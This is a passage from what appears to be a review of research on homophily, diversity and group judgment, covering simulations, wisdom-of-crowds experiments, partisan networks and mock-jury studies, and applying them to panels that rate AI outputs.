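When each person has one friend, few high-cost greens gamble, so green friends seldom have anything useful to report. Homophily then keeps greens on the safe option because few people like them have tried the gamble. Aybas and Jackson call this sample herding. When people have more friends, most high-cost greens have seen a success and taken the gamble. Green friends are then the better source because high costs are twice as common among greens as among blues. If high costs were no more common among greens than blues, homophily would never help the greens.

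The two models give opposite results because having more friends to observe helps in a different way in each. Lobel and Sadler's people receive their clues in advance and see only each other's choices. Similar friends help when people see few choices, because each choice is easier to interpret, but hurt when people see many, because the choices are more likely to repeat the same information. Aybas and Jackson's people see outcomes, and repetition does no harm because a single success by a high-cost friend settles the question. They fail to learn only when no high-cost friend has tried the gamble, which is most likely when they have few friends and those friends come from a group that rarely gambles. Aybas and Jackson also attribute the reversal to the source of the information, since people's own actions determine what anyone can learn in their model, while in Lobel and Sadler's the information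 exists whatever people do.

### Disagreement that leaves time to think

Rater panels are usually small and must reach one decision, so they risk settling too soon, a risk that long chains of people don't face. *Talk Less to Strangers* (2024) examines this risk with simulated teams facing a hidden profile, a task in which members can identify the best choice only by pooling facts that each holds alone.

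Each team has two groups of three members and chooses among three options. There are 18 arguments of random strength, six for each option, and the best option is the one whose arguments have the greatest total strength. Everyone in one group starts with the same three arguments for the second-best option, and everyone in the other group starts with the same three for the worst. Each of the remaining 12 arguments, including all six for the best option, goes to only one person, so both groups start out favouring a wrong option.

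On each turn, one member passes one argument to one colleague, usually a strong argument for the option that the sender currently prefers. The colleague adds up the arguments again and announces any change of mind. The discussion ends when all six members prefer the same option. Homophily affects only which colleague the sender chooses. Without homophily, 60% of messages go to the other group, because three of the five possible recipients belong to that group. When homophily is set to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, only about 7% do.

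More teams chose correctly when homophily was higher. The share that agreed on the best option rose from 51% without homophily to 71% at the high setting when one group held enough arguments to identify that option alone, but only from 34% to 40% when neither group did. When the groups talk freely with each other, the one that favours the second-best option often wins over the other before anyone has raised the scattered arguments for the best one. When they talk less, neither group persuades the other quickly, so the discussion lasts long enough for those arguments to come up. Once a group has found the best option, it seldom changes its mind, so it has time to convince the rest. The philosopher Kevin Zollman had earlier described a similar benefit of temporary disagreement in models of scientific communities, under the name "transient diversity".

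Homophily made discussions longer in every version of the simulation, and it didn't always improve the decision. When one group began with shared arguments for the best option, so that nothing important was hidden, the share of correct decisions fell from 95% to 88% as homophily increased. Homophily still improved decisions on hidden profiles when the simulation had more members, groups, options or arguments, but this improvement comes from the rule that ends the discussion at the first agreement. All the teams would eventually have found the best option if their members had kept exchanging arguments after agreeing, so a rule against closing early could bring some of the same benefit without anyone avoiding strangers. *Talk Less to Strangers* also suggests having groups discuss separately first and then meet, partly because lasting separation could breed mistrust.

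Less contact between subgroups can help even when they don't differ in knowledge. *The Epistemic Role of Diversity in Juries* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2024) simulates 12 jurors who each start with 15 reasons from a pool of 100. Each reason counts for or against guilt with some strength, and the correct verdict is the one that all 100 reasons together support. At each step a random juror states a random reason, and every juror who hears it adds it to their own. The jury stops when all 12 lean the same way. When the jury is split into two subgroups of six and everyone hears every stated reason, the verdict is correct in about 78.6% of runs. When jurors have only a 10% chance of hearing each reason from the other subgroup, it is correct in about 83.5%. Missing reasons delays agreement, and jurors hear more reasons in total during the extra time. On average, a juror holds 45.1 reasons at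 the verdict instead of 36.4.

As contact between the subgroups falls, accuracy rises roughly in a straight line, but the time to a verdict again increases, this time exponentially. With no contact, juries would often fail to agree. In *How Diversity Helps Jury Decisions*, a later chapter on the same simulation, Grim, Singer and colleagues report that the pattern doesn't depend on counting reasons that no juror knew. They also say that practical recommendations don't follow directly from it.

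The jury simulation can also vary who is on the jury separately from who hears whom. When one subgroup tends to know the reasons for guilt and the other the reasons against, evenly divided juries do best. If the subgroups start with no reasons in common, a jury needs at least a quarter of its members from each to do better than chance. If they know different reasons but neither leans toward one side, a mixed jury has only a small advantage. Limiting contact also helps mixed juries. When half the reasons were available to both subgroups and the rest were divided by side, it raised the success rate of evenly divided juries from just over 75% to about 82.5%. Choosing people who know different things and letting them work apart for a while can therefore both help.

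### Disagreement that hardens

Disagreement is useful only if it eventually ends. *Free information disrupts even Bayesian crowds* (Stein, Cruz and colleagues, 2026) simulates 100 agents trying to find out which of two claims, A or B, is true. The true claim is A. Each agent starts with one piece of evidence and knows its quality, which is the probability that it points to the true claim. The average quality is only 0.59, so a sizeable minority begin by believing B. Agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. For example, three pieces of evidence for B, each of quality 0.6, would raise an undecided agent's confidence in B from 50% to 60%, then 69%, then 77%.

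At each step an agent receives evidence from a partner. Homophily here means a preference for partners with similar beliefs. The similarity of two agents is one minus the gap between the probabilities they assign to A, and the chance of choosing a partner is proportional to this similarity raised to a power between 0 and 10. At power 0 all partners are equally likely, while at power 10 an agent is about 35 times as likely to choose a partner with an identical belief as one whose probability differs by 0.3. The partner then passes on up to $k$ pieces of evidence, divided between A and B in proportion to the partner's own belief, choosing the best available for each side. With $k$ at 10, a partner who is 80% confident in B sends eight pieces for B and two for A, if they have that many.

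When agents mixed freely and could exchange a lot of evidence, their beliefs converged on the truth. When they could exchange as much but homophily was high, they split into two opposed camps and did worst. When they could share only a little evidence per exchange, the results were middling at any level of homophily.

Stein and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement in belief the agents achieved, and fitted regressions to the results of 70,000 runs. For the population as a whole, the coefficient was −0.34 for homophily, +0.22 for the amount of evidence per exchange and −0.16 for the interaction of the two. The negative interaction means that homophily does more harm when agents exchange more evidence. If these are standardised coefficients, as the ones for the two camps are, the benefit of exchanging more evidence falls from 0.22 at average homophily to 0.06 at one standard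 deviation above average, and exchanging more evidence does harm above about 1.4 standard deviations. Homophily harmed agents who started out wrong more than those who started out right, with coefficients of −0.47 and −0.16. Even so, talking rarely left the population with no improvement.

Stein and colleagues then changed the assumptions one at a time. The results stayed mostly the same when the population size changed, when each agent started with more evidence, and when agents sent evidence to several others at once. They also held when agents passed on only evidence for their own side, and when they were more likely to reject evidence from outsiders. The effects weakened when the initial evidence was better. All versions had only two possible answers.

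Stein and colleagues describe the agents as perfect processors of information, but the agents treat the evidence they receive as a random sample, even though their partner selected it to match the partner's own belief. A fully rational agent would discount eight pieces of evidence for B from someone already convinced of B. The result applies to people who weigh each piece of evidence correctly but ignore how their partner selected it.

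Homophily improved the decisions of the teams of six but harmed this crowd, probably because the two models define similarity differently. In *Talk Less to Strangers*, people favour members of their own group, and membership never changes. Even at the high homophily setting, about 7% of messages pass between groups, however far apart their opinions are. In the crowd, people favour those who currently agree with them. As the camps become more certain, they become less similar, so contact between them dwindles and the disagreement can become permanent.

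### Raters in a meeting or a shared channel

A developer might call raters together to settle the items they disagree on. In the team and jury simulations, groups that stopped at the first agreement often stopped at a wrong answer, which is a reason not to treat quick agreement as a sign that the answer is right. The developer could let small groups discuss an item separately before a joint meeting that includes people from each group. It would also be sensible to keep the votes raters cast before any discussion, since in Golub and Jackson's example that vote was right and the one partway through was wrong. Separate discussions take time, so they make most sense for difficult items where different raters are likely to have noticed different things. If several raters already know the deciding fact, keeping them apart from the others only delays its spread.

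Other developers let raters post questions and verdicts in a channel that everyone reads. Homophily then has little effect, because nobody chooses whose posts they receive. Golub and Jackson (2008) found in an earlier working paper, *How Homophily Affects Learning and Diffusion in Networks*, that it has no effect on messages that people broadcast. Homophily could matter again if the developer split the channel by language or team. The greater danger in a common channel is the kind of herd that Lobel and Sadler describe, in which later raters give the first few verdicts more weight than what they noticed themselves. Their analysis favours including raters with different leanings. It also suggests asking raters to post their reasons, because a herd hides information only when people see choices without the clues behind them.

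Aybas and Jackson's model fits work in which raters must find the evidence themselves. For example, testers who discuss their attacks on an AI system learn nothing about an attack that none of them has tried. If testers with the same training all avoid a certain method, they need contact with people who use it, and more discussion among themselves won't help.

The percentages from the simulations don't apply to real raters, because the simulated jurors never forget a reason and none of the simulated people defers to a senior colleague or agrees just to finish sooner. Lobel and Sadler's results describe what happens after an unlimited number of choices, while a rater panel may have five members and ten minutes. Measuring how far people move towards one another's answers requires experiments in which real people exchange estimates.

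The models are also of little use for value questions, because each one has a correct answer or a best option built in. *Talk Less to Strangers* acknowledges that if groups value the options differently, someone would first have to redefine what the best decision is. When a developer wants to measure how raters disagree, a discussion that brings them all to the same view removes the disagreement.

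## Experiments with estimating crowds and work teams

Researchers measure how far people move towards one another's answers by asking a factual question, letting each participant answer alone, then showing them others' answers and letting them revise. Because the researchers know the correct answer, they can compare individual and group errors before and after the revision. A control group usually gets the same chances to revise without seeing anyone else's answers, which separates the effect of other people from the effect of thinking again.

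### Estimates that converge

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, recruited 144 students in Zurich and divided them into twelve groups of 12. Each student sat in a closed cubicle and answered each of six questions about Swiss geography and crime five times. Between rounds, students saw none of the others' estimates for two questions, the average of all 12 estimates for another two, and every individual estimate for the last two. They earned 1.40 Swiss francs for an estimate within 10% of the truth and at least 0.35 for one within 40%, but nothing for agreeing with the others.

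In experiments by Lorenz and colleagues, students' estimates moved closer together whenever they saw other people's answers, but the group's combined estimate hardly became more accurate. The researchers combined the estimates with a geometric mean, which averages their logarithms, because a few students gave enormous numbers. When students estimated how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006, the ordinary average of their first estimates was 838 and the geometric mean was 174. The correct number was 198.

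Lorenz and colleagues also counted how many of the 12 estimates were below the true value and how many were above it, and used the smaller number as the group's score. A group with six estimates below and six above scores 6, and a group whose estimates are all too high or all too low scores 0. Seeing others' answers lowered this score by about one point, but the students became more confident.

Simon Farrell objected in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd* (2011) that the same data show individuals' estimates becoming more accurate. Both readings are correct, and the identity for averaged estimates explains why. Suppose 60% of the claims in an AI answer are accurate, and three raters first estimate 50, 62 and 74. After seeing the average, they change their estimates to 61, 62 and 63. The average is 62 both times, so its squared error stays at 4. The raters' average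 squared error falls from 100 to 4.7, because the variance of their estimates falls from 96 to 0.7. Two of the three raters are much closer to the truth, but all three are above it, and someone reading their answers would conclude that the figure lies between 61 and 63.

Rauhut (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, accepted that individual error had fallen and called the side effect "collective tunnel vision". In this example, a developer who needs only the average rating would be unaffected, but one who uses the spread of ratings to decide which items need a second look would lose that signal unless the ratings from before the exchange had been kept.

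### When the average improves too

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, ran a larger experiment with 1,360 people recruited online. In a dissertation with the same title, Becker (2018) describes the experiment and argues that Lorenz and colleagues had too few groups to detect a modest improvement. Participants looked at a picture and estimated a quantity, such as the calories on a plate of food, the number of candies in a jar or the percentage of people wearing hats. They answered three times and earned money for the accuracy of their last estimate.

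Most participants were in networks of 40, where each person saw only the average estimate of the people directly connected to them. In the 13 decentralised networks, everyone had the same number of connections. Between the first and third answers in these networks, the spread of estimates shrank by 43% and the average individual error fell by 23%. The group estimates also improved, but much less, with the error of the median falling by 12% and that of the mean by 10%.

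A mean can improve in this way if accurate people change their answers less than inaccurate ones. Becker and colleagues use the averaging rule

$$\text{new estimate} = \alpha \times \text{own estimate} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{neighbours' average}$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight a person gives to their own answer. Take two raters and a true value of 60. One says 60 and has an $\alpha$ of 0.8, and the other says 90 and has an $\alpha$ of 0.4. After one exchange they say 66 and 72, so their mean has moved from 75 to 69. If both had an $\alpha$ of 0.6, they would say 72 and 78, and the mean would stay at 75.

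In Becker and colleagues' experiment, people whose initial estimates were further off tended to revise them more (a correlation of 0.41). This is partly because people who are far off also tend to be far from their neighbours' estimates, so they have further to move. After the researchers controlled for that distance, the correlation was still 0.25, so people seem to have had some sense of whether they knew the answer. This would not hold for a question with a tempting wrong answer, like the Philadelphia question, if people who got it wrong were as sure as those who got it right.

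Another 13 networks were centralised, meaning one person had far more connections than the rest. These groups became more accurate when the central person's first estimate was on the same side of the group's estimate as the true answer, and less accurate when it was on the other side. Raters who all see a lead annotator's verdict before giving their own are in much the same position.

However, whether equal influence is best depends on the shape of the first estimates. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including the two above. When a few people give wildly high numbers, as with the Swiss murders, they dominate an ordinary average, and a group that drifts towards one randomly chosen member will usually end up closer to the truth. When the estimates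 are spread more evenly around the middle, equal influence gives smaller errors. Ratings from 1 to 5 can't include a wildly high number, so the second case is probably the relevant one for most work with AI outputs.

### Groups from a single party

None of these experiments set out to vary how alike the participants were. *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, by Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola (2019), provides the strongest evidence that like-minded groups can learn from one another. Its two online experiments involved 2,240 people in all-Republican or all-Democratic groups, as Sloat reported in *Polarizing Echo Chambers Had an Unexpected Effect on Political Misinformation*. The questions were factual but known to bring out party bias. One asked for the US unemployment rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Participants answered, saw the average answer of peers from their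 own party, and could then revise.

The single-party groups' answers became more accurate, and the gap between the parties narrowed although no Republican had seen a Democrat's answer or the reverse. Many theories of polarisation predict that such groups will instead become more extreme and less accurate. The mechanism from the candy-jar experiment would explain both results. Members of each group shared a party but differed in what they knew, and if those who knew the unemployment rate held on to their answers more firmly than those who were guessing, each party's average would move towards the truth and therefore towards the other party's average.

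Becker pointed out that participants were motivated to be accurate and that people who want to stir up controversy might behave differently (GW School of Media and Public Affairs, *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think*). Raters answering checkable questions are probably more like the participants if they are paid for being right. Raters paid for agreeing with the majority have a reason to converge whether or not the majority is right.

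Each group in this experiment came from a single party, so the experiment can't show whether mixed groups would have done better. *Social Learning and Partisan Bias in the Interpretation of Climate Trends* (Guilbeault, Becker and Centola, 2018) compared single-party and mixed groups directly, but only in a small additional test.

### One graph, with and without party labels

Guilbeault and colleagues recruited 2,400 people for their main experiment, half conservative and half liberal, and showed them a NASA graph of Arctic sea ice. The last point on the graph turns upwards, although the 30-year trend is a steady decline, as PBS explained in *How seeing a political logo can impair your understanding of facts*. Participants forecast the amount of ice in 2025, and the researchers counted the direction of a forecast as right if it was below that last point. An exact answer earned $2.50 and less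 accurate ones earned less, but participants knew only that accuracy would earn them money.

On the first try, 60.6% of conservatives and 74.1% of liberals got the direction right, including the additional test. Participants in the control groups, who revised twice on their own, improved by only 3 to 5 percentage points. Others joined mixed networks of 20 conservatives and 20 liberals, where each person saw the average answer of four neighbours. Sloane reports in *Can Social Media Networks Reduce Political Polarization on Climate Change* that 88% of conservatives and 86% of liberals in these networks got the direction right in the end when nothing on the screen referred to politics. The improvement disappeared when the Republican elephant and the Democratic donkey appeared at the bottom of the screen, according to Sloane.

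That last result is less clear-cut than it sounds. Guilbeault and colleagues also measured how far each forecast was from the value that NASA's projections imply, about 4 million square kilometres. The average error fell by these amounts, in millions of square kilometres:

| Condition | Conservatives | Liberals |
|---|---|---|
| Revising alone | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Mixed network, no political cues | 0.57 | 0.26 |
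| Mixed network, party logos | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Mixed network, neighbours' ideology shown | 0.57 | 0.58 |

By this measure, conservatives learned as much with the cues as without them. (One unusual group pulls down the liberals' figure of 0.26, and the median for that condition is 0.35.) The cues mattered more for conservatives who had started with the wrong direction. Without cues, they lowered their forecasts by 0.45 million square kilometres more than similar people working alone, but with either kind of cue, Guilbeault and colleagues detected no such difference. So the cues may have kept some people from switching their forecasts from "more ice" to "less ice" without stopping conservatives in general from adjusting their numbers. All of this evidence comes from a single question.

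A follow-up with 677 people tested the labels under tighter control by showing every participant the same four invented answers, two above the last point of the graph and two below it. For some participants, the high answers were labeled "conservative" and the low ones "liberal". Conservatives improved significantly without the labels but not with them, whereas liberals improved either way. Guilbeault and colleagues report separate tests for the two groups of conservatives but no test of the difference between the groups, which weakens the evidence that the labels caused that difference.

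The small additional test used five networks of only conservatives and five of only liberals, without cues. By the end, 71.3% of conservatives in these networks had the direction right, compared with 88.3% of conservatives in the mixed networks. Mixing therefore helped the side that was wrong more often, while liberals did about equally well in either kind of network.

Guilbeault and colleagues report no significant improvement in the all-conservative networks, but the share of members who were right rose roughly 12 points from about 59%. With five groups, the test they used could hardly have found a significant change. The test calculates how often chance alone would produce a result at least as strong, and researchers conventionally call a result significant if that figure is below 5%. Even if all five groups improve, the exact version of the test gives 6.25%.

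The two studies are therefore compatible. In the 2019 experiment, one-party groups improved on their own first answers. The sea-ice experiment suggests that such groups improve less than mixed ones when one side is especially prone to a particular misreading. Party cues appeared only in its mixed networks, so the results with cues show what can spoil an exchange between two parties but aren't evidence of how one party does on its own.

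Developers should therefore hide names and affiliations when raters exchange estimates on politically charged items. A pool drawn from one camp is riskiest on items that this camp tends to misread. Letting raters express doubt may also help. In *Probabilistic social learning improves the public's judgments of news veracity*, people who judged whether news was true were more likely to improve when they exchanged probabilities than when they exchanged yes-or-no verdicts, which don't distinguish someone who is 55% sure from someone who is 99% sure. This held whatever their politics. An earlier version, *Probabilistic Social Learning Improves the Public's Detection of Misinformation* (2020), adds that partisan differences shrank when people exchanged probabilities but stayed entrenched when they exchanged verdicts.

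In all of these experiments, the researchers decided whose answers each person saw. When people choose, they tend to pick others like themselves (homophily). *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) found that people thought those who shared their politics were better at a task unrelated to politics, and turned to them for help even when others were more accurate. In *Partisanship and Social Learning* (2022), participants followed the beliefs of their own party and of mixed groups, but were less willing to consult or follow opponents. They sought far less advice of any kind once they had a reliable outside source. For raters of checkable claims, access to a good reference work may matter more than who their colleagues are.

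### Teams that produce something together

Errors can cancel out in a crowd's estimates, but Becker points out that combining two poor solutions to a problem doesn't guarantee a good one.

Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019), in *The wisdom of polarized crowds*, analysed millions of edits to Wikipedia and found that politically diverse teams of editors produced better articles than teams of moderates or of people from one side. But editors choose which articles they work on, so political diversity may not be the cause. People willing to edit alongside opponents may be unusually patient, or articles that attract both sides may get more attention from everyone.

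The broadest evidence on ordinary teams comes from *The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance* (2024), a meta-analysis by Lukas Wallrich and colleagues that combines 2,638 correlations from 615 earlier reports. It distinguishes demographic diversity (such as differences in age or ethnicity), job-related diversity (such as differences in professional background), and cognitive diversity (differences in how people think). Each type had an average correlation with team performance that was positive but below 0.1.

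With a correlation of 0.1, differences in diversity account for only 1% of the variation in performance. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 53% of teams in the more diverse half would perform better than the median team, compared with 47% in the less diverse half. The true average correlations are smaller still, so a team's diversity is almost no help in predicting how well it will do.

An average near zero could result from large benefits in some settings and large costs in others. Wallrich and colleagues looked for such settings and found few. The correlations were somewhat more positive for complex tasks and creative work, and in cultures that put less emphasis on hierarchy and on the group. Neither how long a team had existed nor how much its members depended on one another made a substantial difference.

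These results are a good reason to doubt that making a team more diverse will by itself improve its work. They are weaker evidence about raters who vote separately, with the majority deciding, because those raters do not have to coordinate. In a work team, the difficulty of working with unfamiliar people can offset what their knowledge adds. Most of the underlying studies observed existing teams, so their correlations may partly reflect which organisations form diverse teams.

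### Diversity that people can see

Sheen Levine and colleagues tested a different possible benefit in *Ethnic Diversity Deflates Price Bubbles* (2014). People might examine others' decisions more carefully when the others look different from them, even if nobody in the group has extra knowledge. The researchers set up small stock markets in Southeast Asia and North America and randomly assigned participants to ethnically homogeneous or mixed markets. Participants traded for real money and had the information to work out what the stocks were worth.

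Market prices were 58% closer to the true values in the mixed markets. In the homogeneous markets, traders were more likely to accept inflated prices, their pricing errors were more strongly correlated, and prices crashed harder when a bubble burst. Levine and colleagues concluded that people place too much confidence in the decisions of others who resemble them.

Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause and effect than the correlations from existing teams. But everyone in a market responds to the same prices, so the strength of the evidence depends on the number of markets, which is much smaller than the number of trades. The evidence for careless checking is also weaker than the evidence for the price difference, since Levine and colleagues inferred carelessness mainly from the offers that traders accepted. Some traders may have known that the price was wrong and paid it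 anyway because they expected to resell the stock for even more, a motive that raters lack.

If the explanation is right, visible difference made the traders less willing to go along with others, much as the party labels may have done with the sea-ice graph. This helped in the market, where the prices others accepted were a poor guide to value, but hurt with the graph, because the neighbours' average contained information that many conservatives needed. Neither effect can occur among raters who work separately and learn nothing about one another. When raters review a colleague's verdict, the market experiment suggests hiding it until they have recorded their own, which protects against undue trust whoever the colleague is.

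## Evidence from juries

In the stock-market experiment, the researchers could only infer from prices how carefully traders examined one another's decisions. Jury researchers can record a discussion, count the facts and mistakes in it, and note who contributed each one. A jury also has to agree on a verdict, usually unanimously, so researchers can study how much a few outnumbered members affect it.

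Most of the experiments use mock juries, whose members watch or read about a case and then deliberate as if in court. These experiments mainly vary the jurors' race, which is only one kind of shared background but has long been a subject of dispute in American courts.

### One trial before mixed and all-White juries

The psychologist Samuel Sommers recruited 200 people in Michigan for *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making* (2006). Most had reported to a county courthouse for jury duty. They formed 29 six-person juries, 15 with four White and two Black members and 14 with only White members. (The 200 include 26 White alternates, who left before the discussion.) Each jury watched a 30-minute video summary of a real trial in which a Black man was charged with sexually assaulting White victims. Neither victim could identify the attacker's face, and hair and semen from the scene were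 consistent with the defendant's but not a definite match. The jurors privately recorded a verdict and then had an hour to reach a unanimous one.

Sommers had three people score the recordings against a list of 46 facts about the case. The mixed juries discussed 30.5 of these facts on average, and the all-White juries 25.9. The mixed juries also made fewer inaccurate statements, 4.14 against 7.28, even though they talked for longer (51 minutes against 38). The difference in length is not quite statistically significant by itself, but it is once Sommers controls for how evenly the first votes were split, because evenly split juries tend to talk longer and the all-White juries were more evenly split.

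One might expect the two Black members to have supplied most of the additional facts. The averages per person tell a different story:

| | White jurors, all-White juries | White jurors, mixed juries | Black jurors, mixed juries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts raised first | 4.32 | 5.27 | 4.70 |
| Inaccurate statements | 1.21 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Guilty votes before discussion | 50.5% | 33.8% | 23.3% |

If the four White members of a mixed jury had each raised 4.32 facts, the average for White jurors on all-White juries, the jury would have discussed 26.7 facts instead of 30.5. So White members account for about 3.8 of the 4.6 additional facts, and Black members for the other 0.8. This split is approximate because only the first person to mention a fact got credit for it, and someone else might have raised it later. Mixed juries also made 3.1 fewer mistakes, and White members account for 1.9 of that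 reduction, which is close to their share of the seats.

Black members did raise more topics related to race. The mixed juries were also more willing to discuss racism. In all five all-White juries that brought it up, somebody objected that it was irrelevant, compared with only two of the nine mixed juries that brought it up.

### What the mere presence of others can do

Discussion can't explain the last row of the table, because the jurors voted before deliberating, though they could already see who else was on their jury. About a third of White jurors in mixed juries thought the defendant guilty, compared with half of those in all-White juries. Those in mixed juries also gave a lower probability that he had committed the crime, 61% on average compared with 69%.

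Sommers suggests that sitting with Black jurors reminded White jurors to guard against prejudice, which made them examine the evidence more carefully. White jurors may also have been more careful because they expected to have to justify their views to people unlike themselves, or because they wanted those people's approval. Sommers did not measure any of these motives.

Before the video, half of the juries in the experiment answered questions about racism in the legal system and their own prejudices. Before the discussion, 34% of these jurors voted guilty, compared with 47% of jurors who had answered neutral questions. But the questions had no reliable effect on what the jurors said to each other. A reminder about prejudice may therefore be enough to shift votes, while a fuller discussion may require something else, such as expecting to face people who could disagree.

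Sommers cites a similar result from Anthony Antonio and colleagues (2004), who had White students discuss child labour or the death penalty. Some groups included one Black member who secretly worked for the researchers. White students in those groups later wrote essays with more complex reasoning than students in all-White groups. There was weak evidence of the same difference before the discussion began.

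People may become more careful because they expect to face others who differ from them. If so, a developer who collects separate, anonymous ratings from a mixed pool may get a wider range of views but has no reason to expect the extra care that Sommers observed.

The experiment has several limits. Only one jury, an all-White one, convicted the defendant. The rest acquitted him or failed to agree within the hour, so Sommers couldn't compare verdicts. The people who scored the recordings didn't know what Sommers expected to find, but they could see the jurors' race, which may have influenced their scoring. There were no all-Black juries, so it is unclear whether the mixture itself mattered or only the presence of Black jurors. Nobody knew the correct verdict, so the experiment couldn't establish whether jurors in mixed juries, who were more accurate about the testimony, were also more accurate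 about guilt.

### What later experiments confirmed

Sommers used only a Black defendant, so it is unclear whether racially mixed juries are more thorough in general or only when the defendant is the same race as some of the jurors. Peter-Hagene (2019), in *Jurors' cognitive depletion and performance during jury deliberation*, also varied the defendant's race. Each six-person jury had four real jurors, all White, and two confederates, who were either both Black or both White.

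When the defendant was Black, jurors in mixed juries again discussed more facts than those in all-White juries. When the defendant was White, the difference was not significant. All-White juries discussed more facts about a White defendant than about a Black one, whereas mixed juries treated the two more equally. This suggests that serving with Black jurors prompted White jurors to give a Black defendant as much attention as they would have given a White one. A mixed panel of raters might likewise take more care over a reply about a group that some of the raters belong to, but not over a question on an unrelated topic, such as cake pans.

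Peter-Hagene's jurors were less likely to convict the Black defendant than the White one, both before and after deliberation, in mixed and all-White juries. The results support Sommers's finding that mixed juries discuss a case more fully, but give little support to the idea that White jurors need to sit on a mixed jury to be lenient towards a Black defendant. The Russell Sage Foundation, a social-science funder, describes two studies by Mona Lynch in which discussing a drug conspiracy case as a group made mock jurors less willing to convict a Black defendant relative to a White one, which Lynch had not expected. Which defendant a group favors may depend on the case, the place and the year.

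In Peter-Hagene's experiment, jurors in the mixed juries were more mentally drained afterwards, but the drained jurors did not contribute less to the discussion.

Amanda Bergold and Margaret Kovera came closer to testing accuracy. In work published in 2022, which Bergold summarises for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, 433 Black and White members of the public deliberated in juries of four to seven. Some juries heard a strong case against the defendant and others a weak one, so the researchers could test whether mixed juries were better at telling strong cases from weak ones, even though the right verdict was uncertain.

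All the juries gave verdicts that fitted the strength of the evidence, which left mixed juries little room to do better. A harder pair of cases might have produced a difference. But the mixed juries did reason at a higher level. When scoring the reasoning, Bergold and Kovera gave credit for noticing a discrepancy in the defence's account, for example, but not for merely repeating that the defendant had been slow to go outside.

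Their second study, of 329 students, did not involve race. A game with Monopoly money made some students feel temporarily richer and more powerful than others. Mixed groups then deliberated more thoroughly than groups with only one kind of student. The researchers had created the difference minutes earlier, so it is very unlikely to have given the mixed groups any new knowledge. The result is therefore further evidence that people can behave differently when they notice that others are not like them.

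Richer discussion is the finding that has held up best, but none of these experiments has yet shown that it leads to better verdicts.

### Opinions that move and verdicts that don't

With only 29 juries, Sommers had little chance of detecting an effect on verdicts. *The Effects of Racial Diversity in Citizen Decision-Making Bodies* (Karpowitz, Mendelberg and colleagues, 2024) analysed an experiment that had randomly assigned 2,694 people to 449 six-person juries. These juries decided how severely to punish companies whose products or conduct had injured someone. The 15 cases included one about a faulty wheelchair lift and one about a child who had swallowed allergy medicine.

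Each jury deliberated twice and had to be unanimous both times. About half the juries first chose a punishment on a scale from 0 to 8 and then an amount of money, and the others did the reverse. Between the two discussions, every juror privately recorded a preference for the second decision. These records showed whether the first discussion had changed jurors' minds, separately from what the group decided.

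The jurors came from Phoenix, Arizona, and 85% were White. In an appendix, Karpowitz and colleagues report that before any discussion, jurors of colour favoured punishment about 10 points harsher than White jurors did, on a scale converted to run from 0 to 100. White jurors' opinions at that stage did not differ between mixed and all-White juries, unlike in Sommers's experiment. This may be because a dispute over a wheelchair lift gives White jurors little reason to worry about appearing prejudiced.

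Discussion changed opinions. Afterwards, jurors with at least two colleagues of colour favoured a rating 8 to 10 points harsher than jurors whose colleagues were all White, depending on the control variables. The difference in the amount of money they favoured was 4 to 6 points when converted to a similar scale. Both White jurors and jurors of colour changed their views.

Yet juries with more members of colour did not reach harsher verdicts. This result is less certain than the one about opinions, because there are six opinions for every verdict. On the same 100-point scale, verdicts had a standard deviation of about 33 points, and about one jury in six reached no verdict in a given round. A simple comparison of the 154 all-White juries with the 87 that had at least two members of colour would miss a true difference of 10 points about half the time. Controlling for the case each jury heard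 makes the comparison more precise, but it could still miss an effect of a few points.

There is a second reason to doubt that the changed opinions carried over fully into the verdicts. Jurors whose preferences are far from everyone else's have less influence on the final decision. *Is diversifying groups enough for minority views to shape decisions?*, a Journal of Politics summary by the same researchers, reports that this disadvantage was about 50% larger for jurors of colour than for White jurors who disagreed with their group to a similar degree. Being outnumbered therefore explains only part of the disadvantage for jurors of colour.

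Jury simulations usually assume that a reason carries the same weight whoever states it. Elder, Karpowitz and Mendelberg, in *Race, Voice, and Authority in Discussion Groups* (2025), tested this assumption by comparing what people said in 407 six-person groups with the preferences they had recorded in private. Members of colour spoke less than White members and were less likely to mention their own preference. When members disagreed with their group, the others adopted White members' preferences more often than those of members of colour.

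These gaps remained when the researchers controlled for education, income and what people wanted at the outset. But race can't be assigned at random, so some unmeasured difference, such as experience of speaking in meetings, could explain part of the gaps. The discussions took place before the Black Lives Matter movement, although Elder and colleagues give reasons to think the pattern persists.

Sommers put two Black members in each mixed jury because earlier research on conformity suggested that a lone dissenter often gives in, while someone with an ally can hold out. In the groups that Elder and colleagues studied, however, members of colour did not speak up more when there were two of them. Groups with an equal split might behave differently, but only 12 of the 449 juries in this experiment had three or more members of colour, too few to tell.

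A developer who adds one or two people with a different background to a panel of raters therefore can't assume that the panel's joint verdict will reflect the newcomers' views. Besides keeping the votes from before the discussion, the developer could have the chair read out everyone's reasons. Recording private judgments again afterwards would show whether the discussion had changed people's minds or only led some to give way. The jury experiments did not test these inexpensive precautions.

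### Chance differences in real jury pools

Mock jurors know that their decision won't send anyone to prison. Real verdicts have consequences, but they are harder to study because lawyers influence who sits on the jury. In most American trials, a judge first removes people who can't be impartial. The prosecution and the defence may then each use a limited number of peremptory strikes, which reject others without giving a reason. The law forbids strikes based on race, but several studies have found that race still influences them.

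Bradbury and Williams, in *Diversity and Citizen Participation*, found that real juries with a higher share of Black members were less likely to convict Black defendants. Black jurors may have changed the verdicts, or prosecutors may have tried harder to remove Black jurors in certain kinds of case, so that mixed juries heard different cases from all-White ones.

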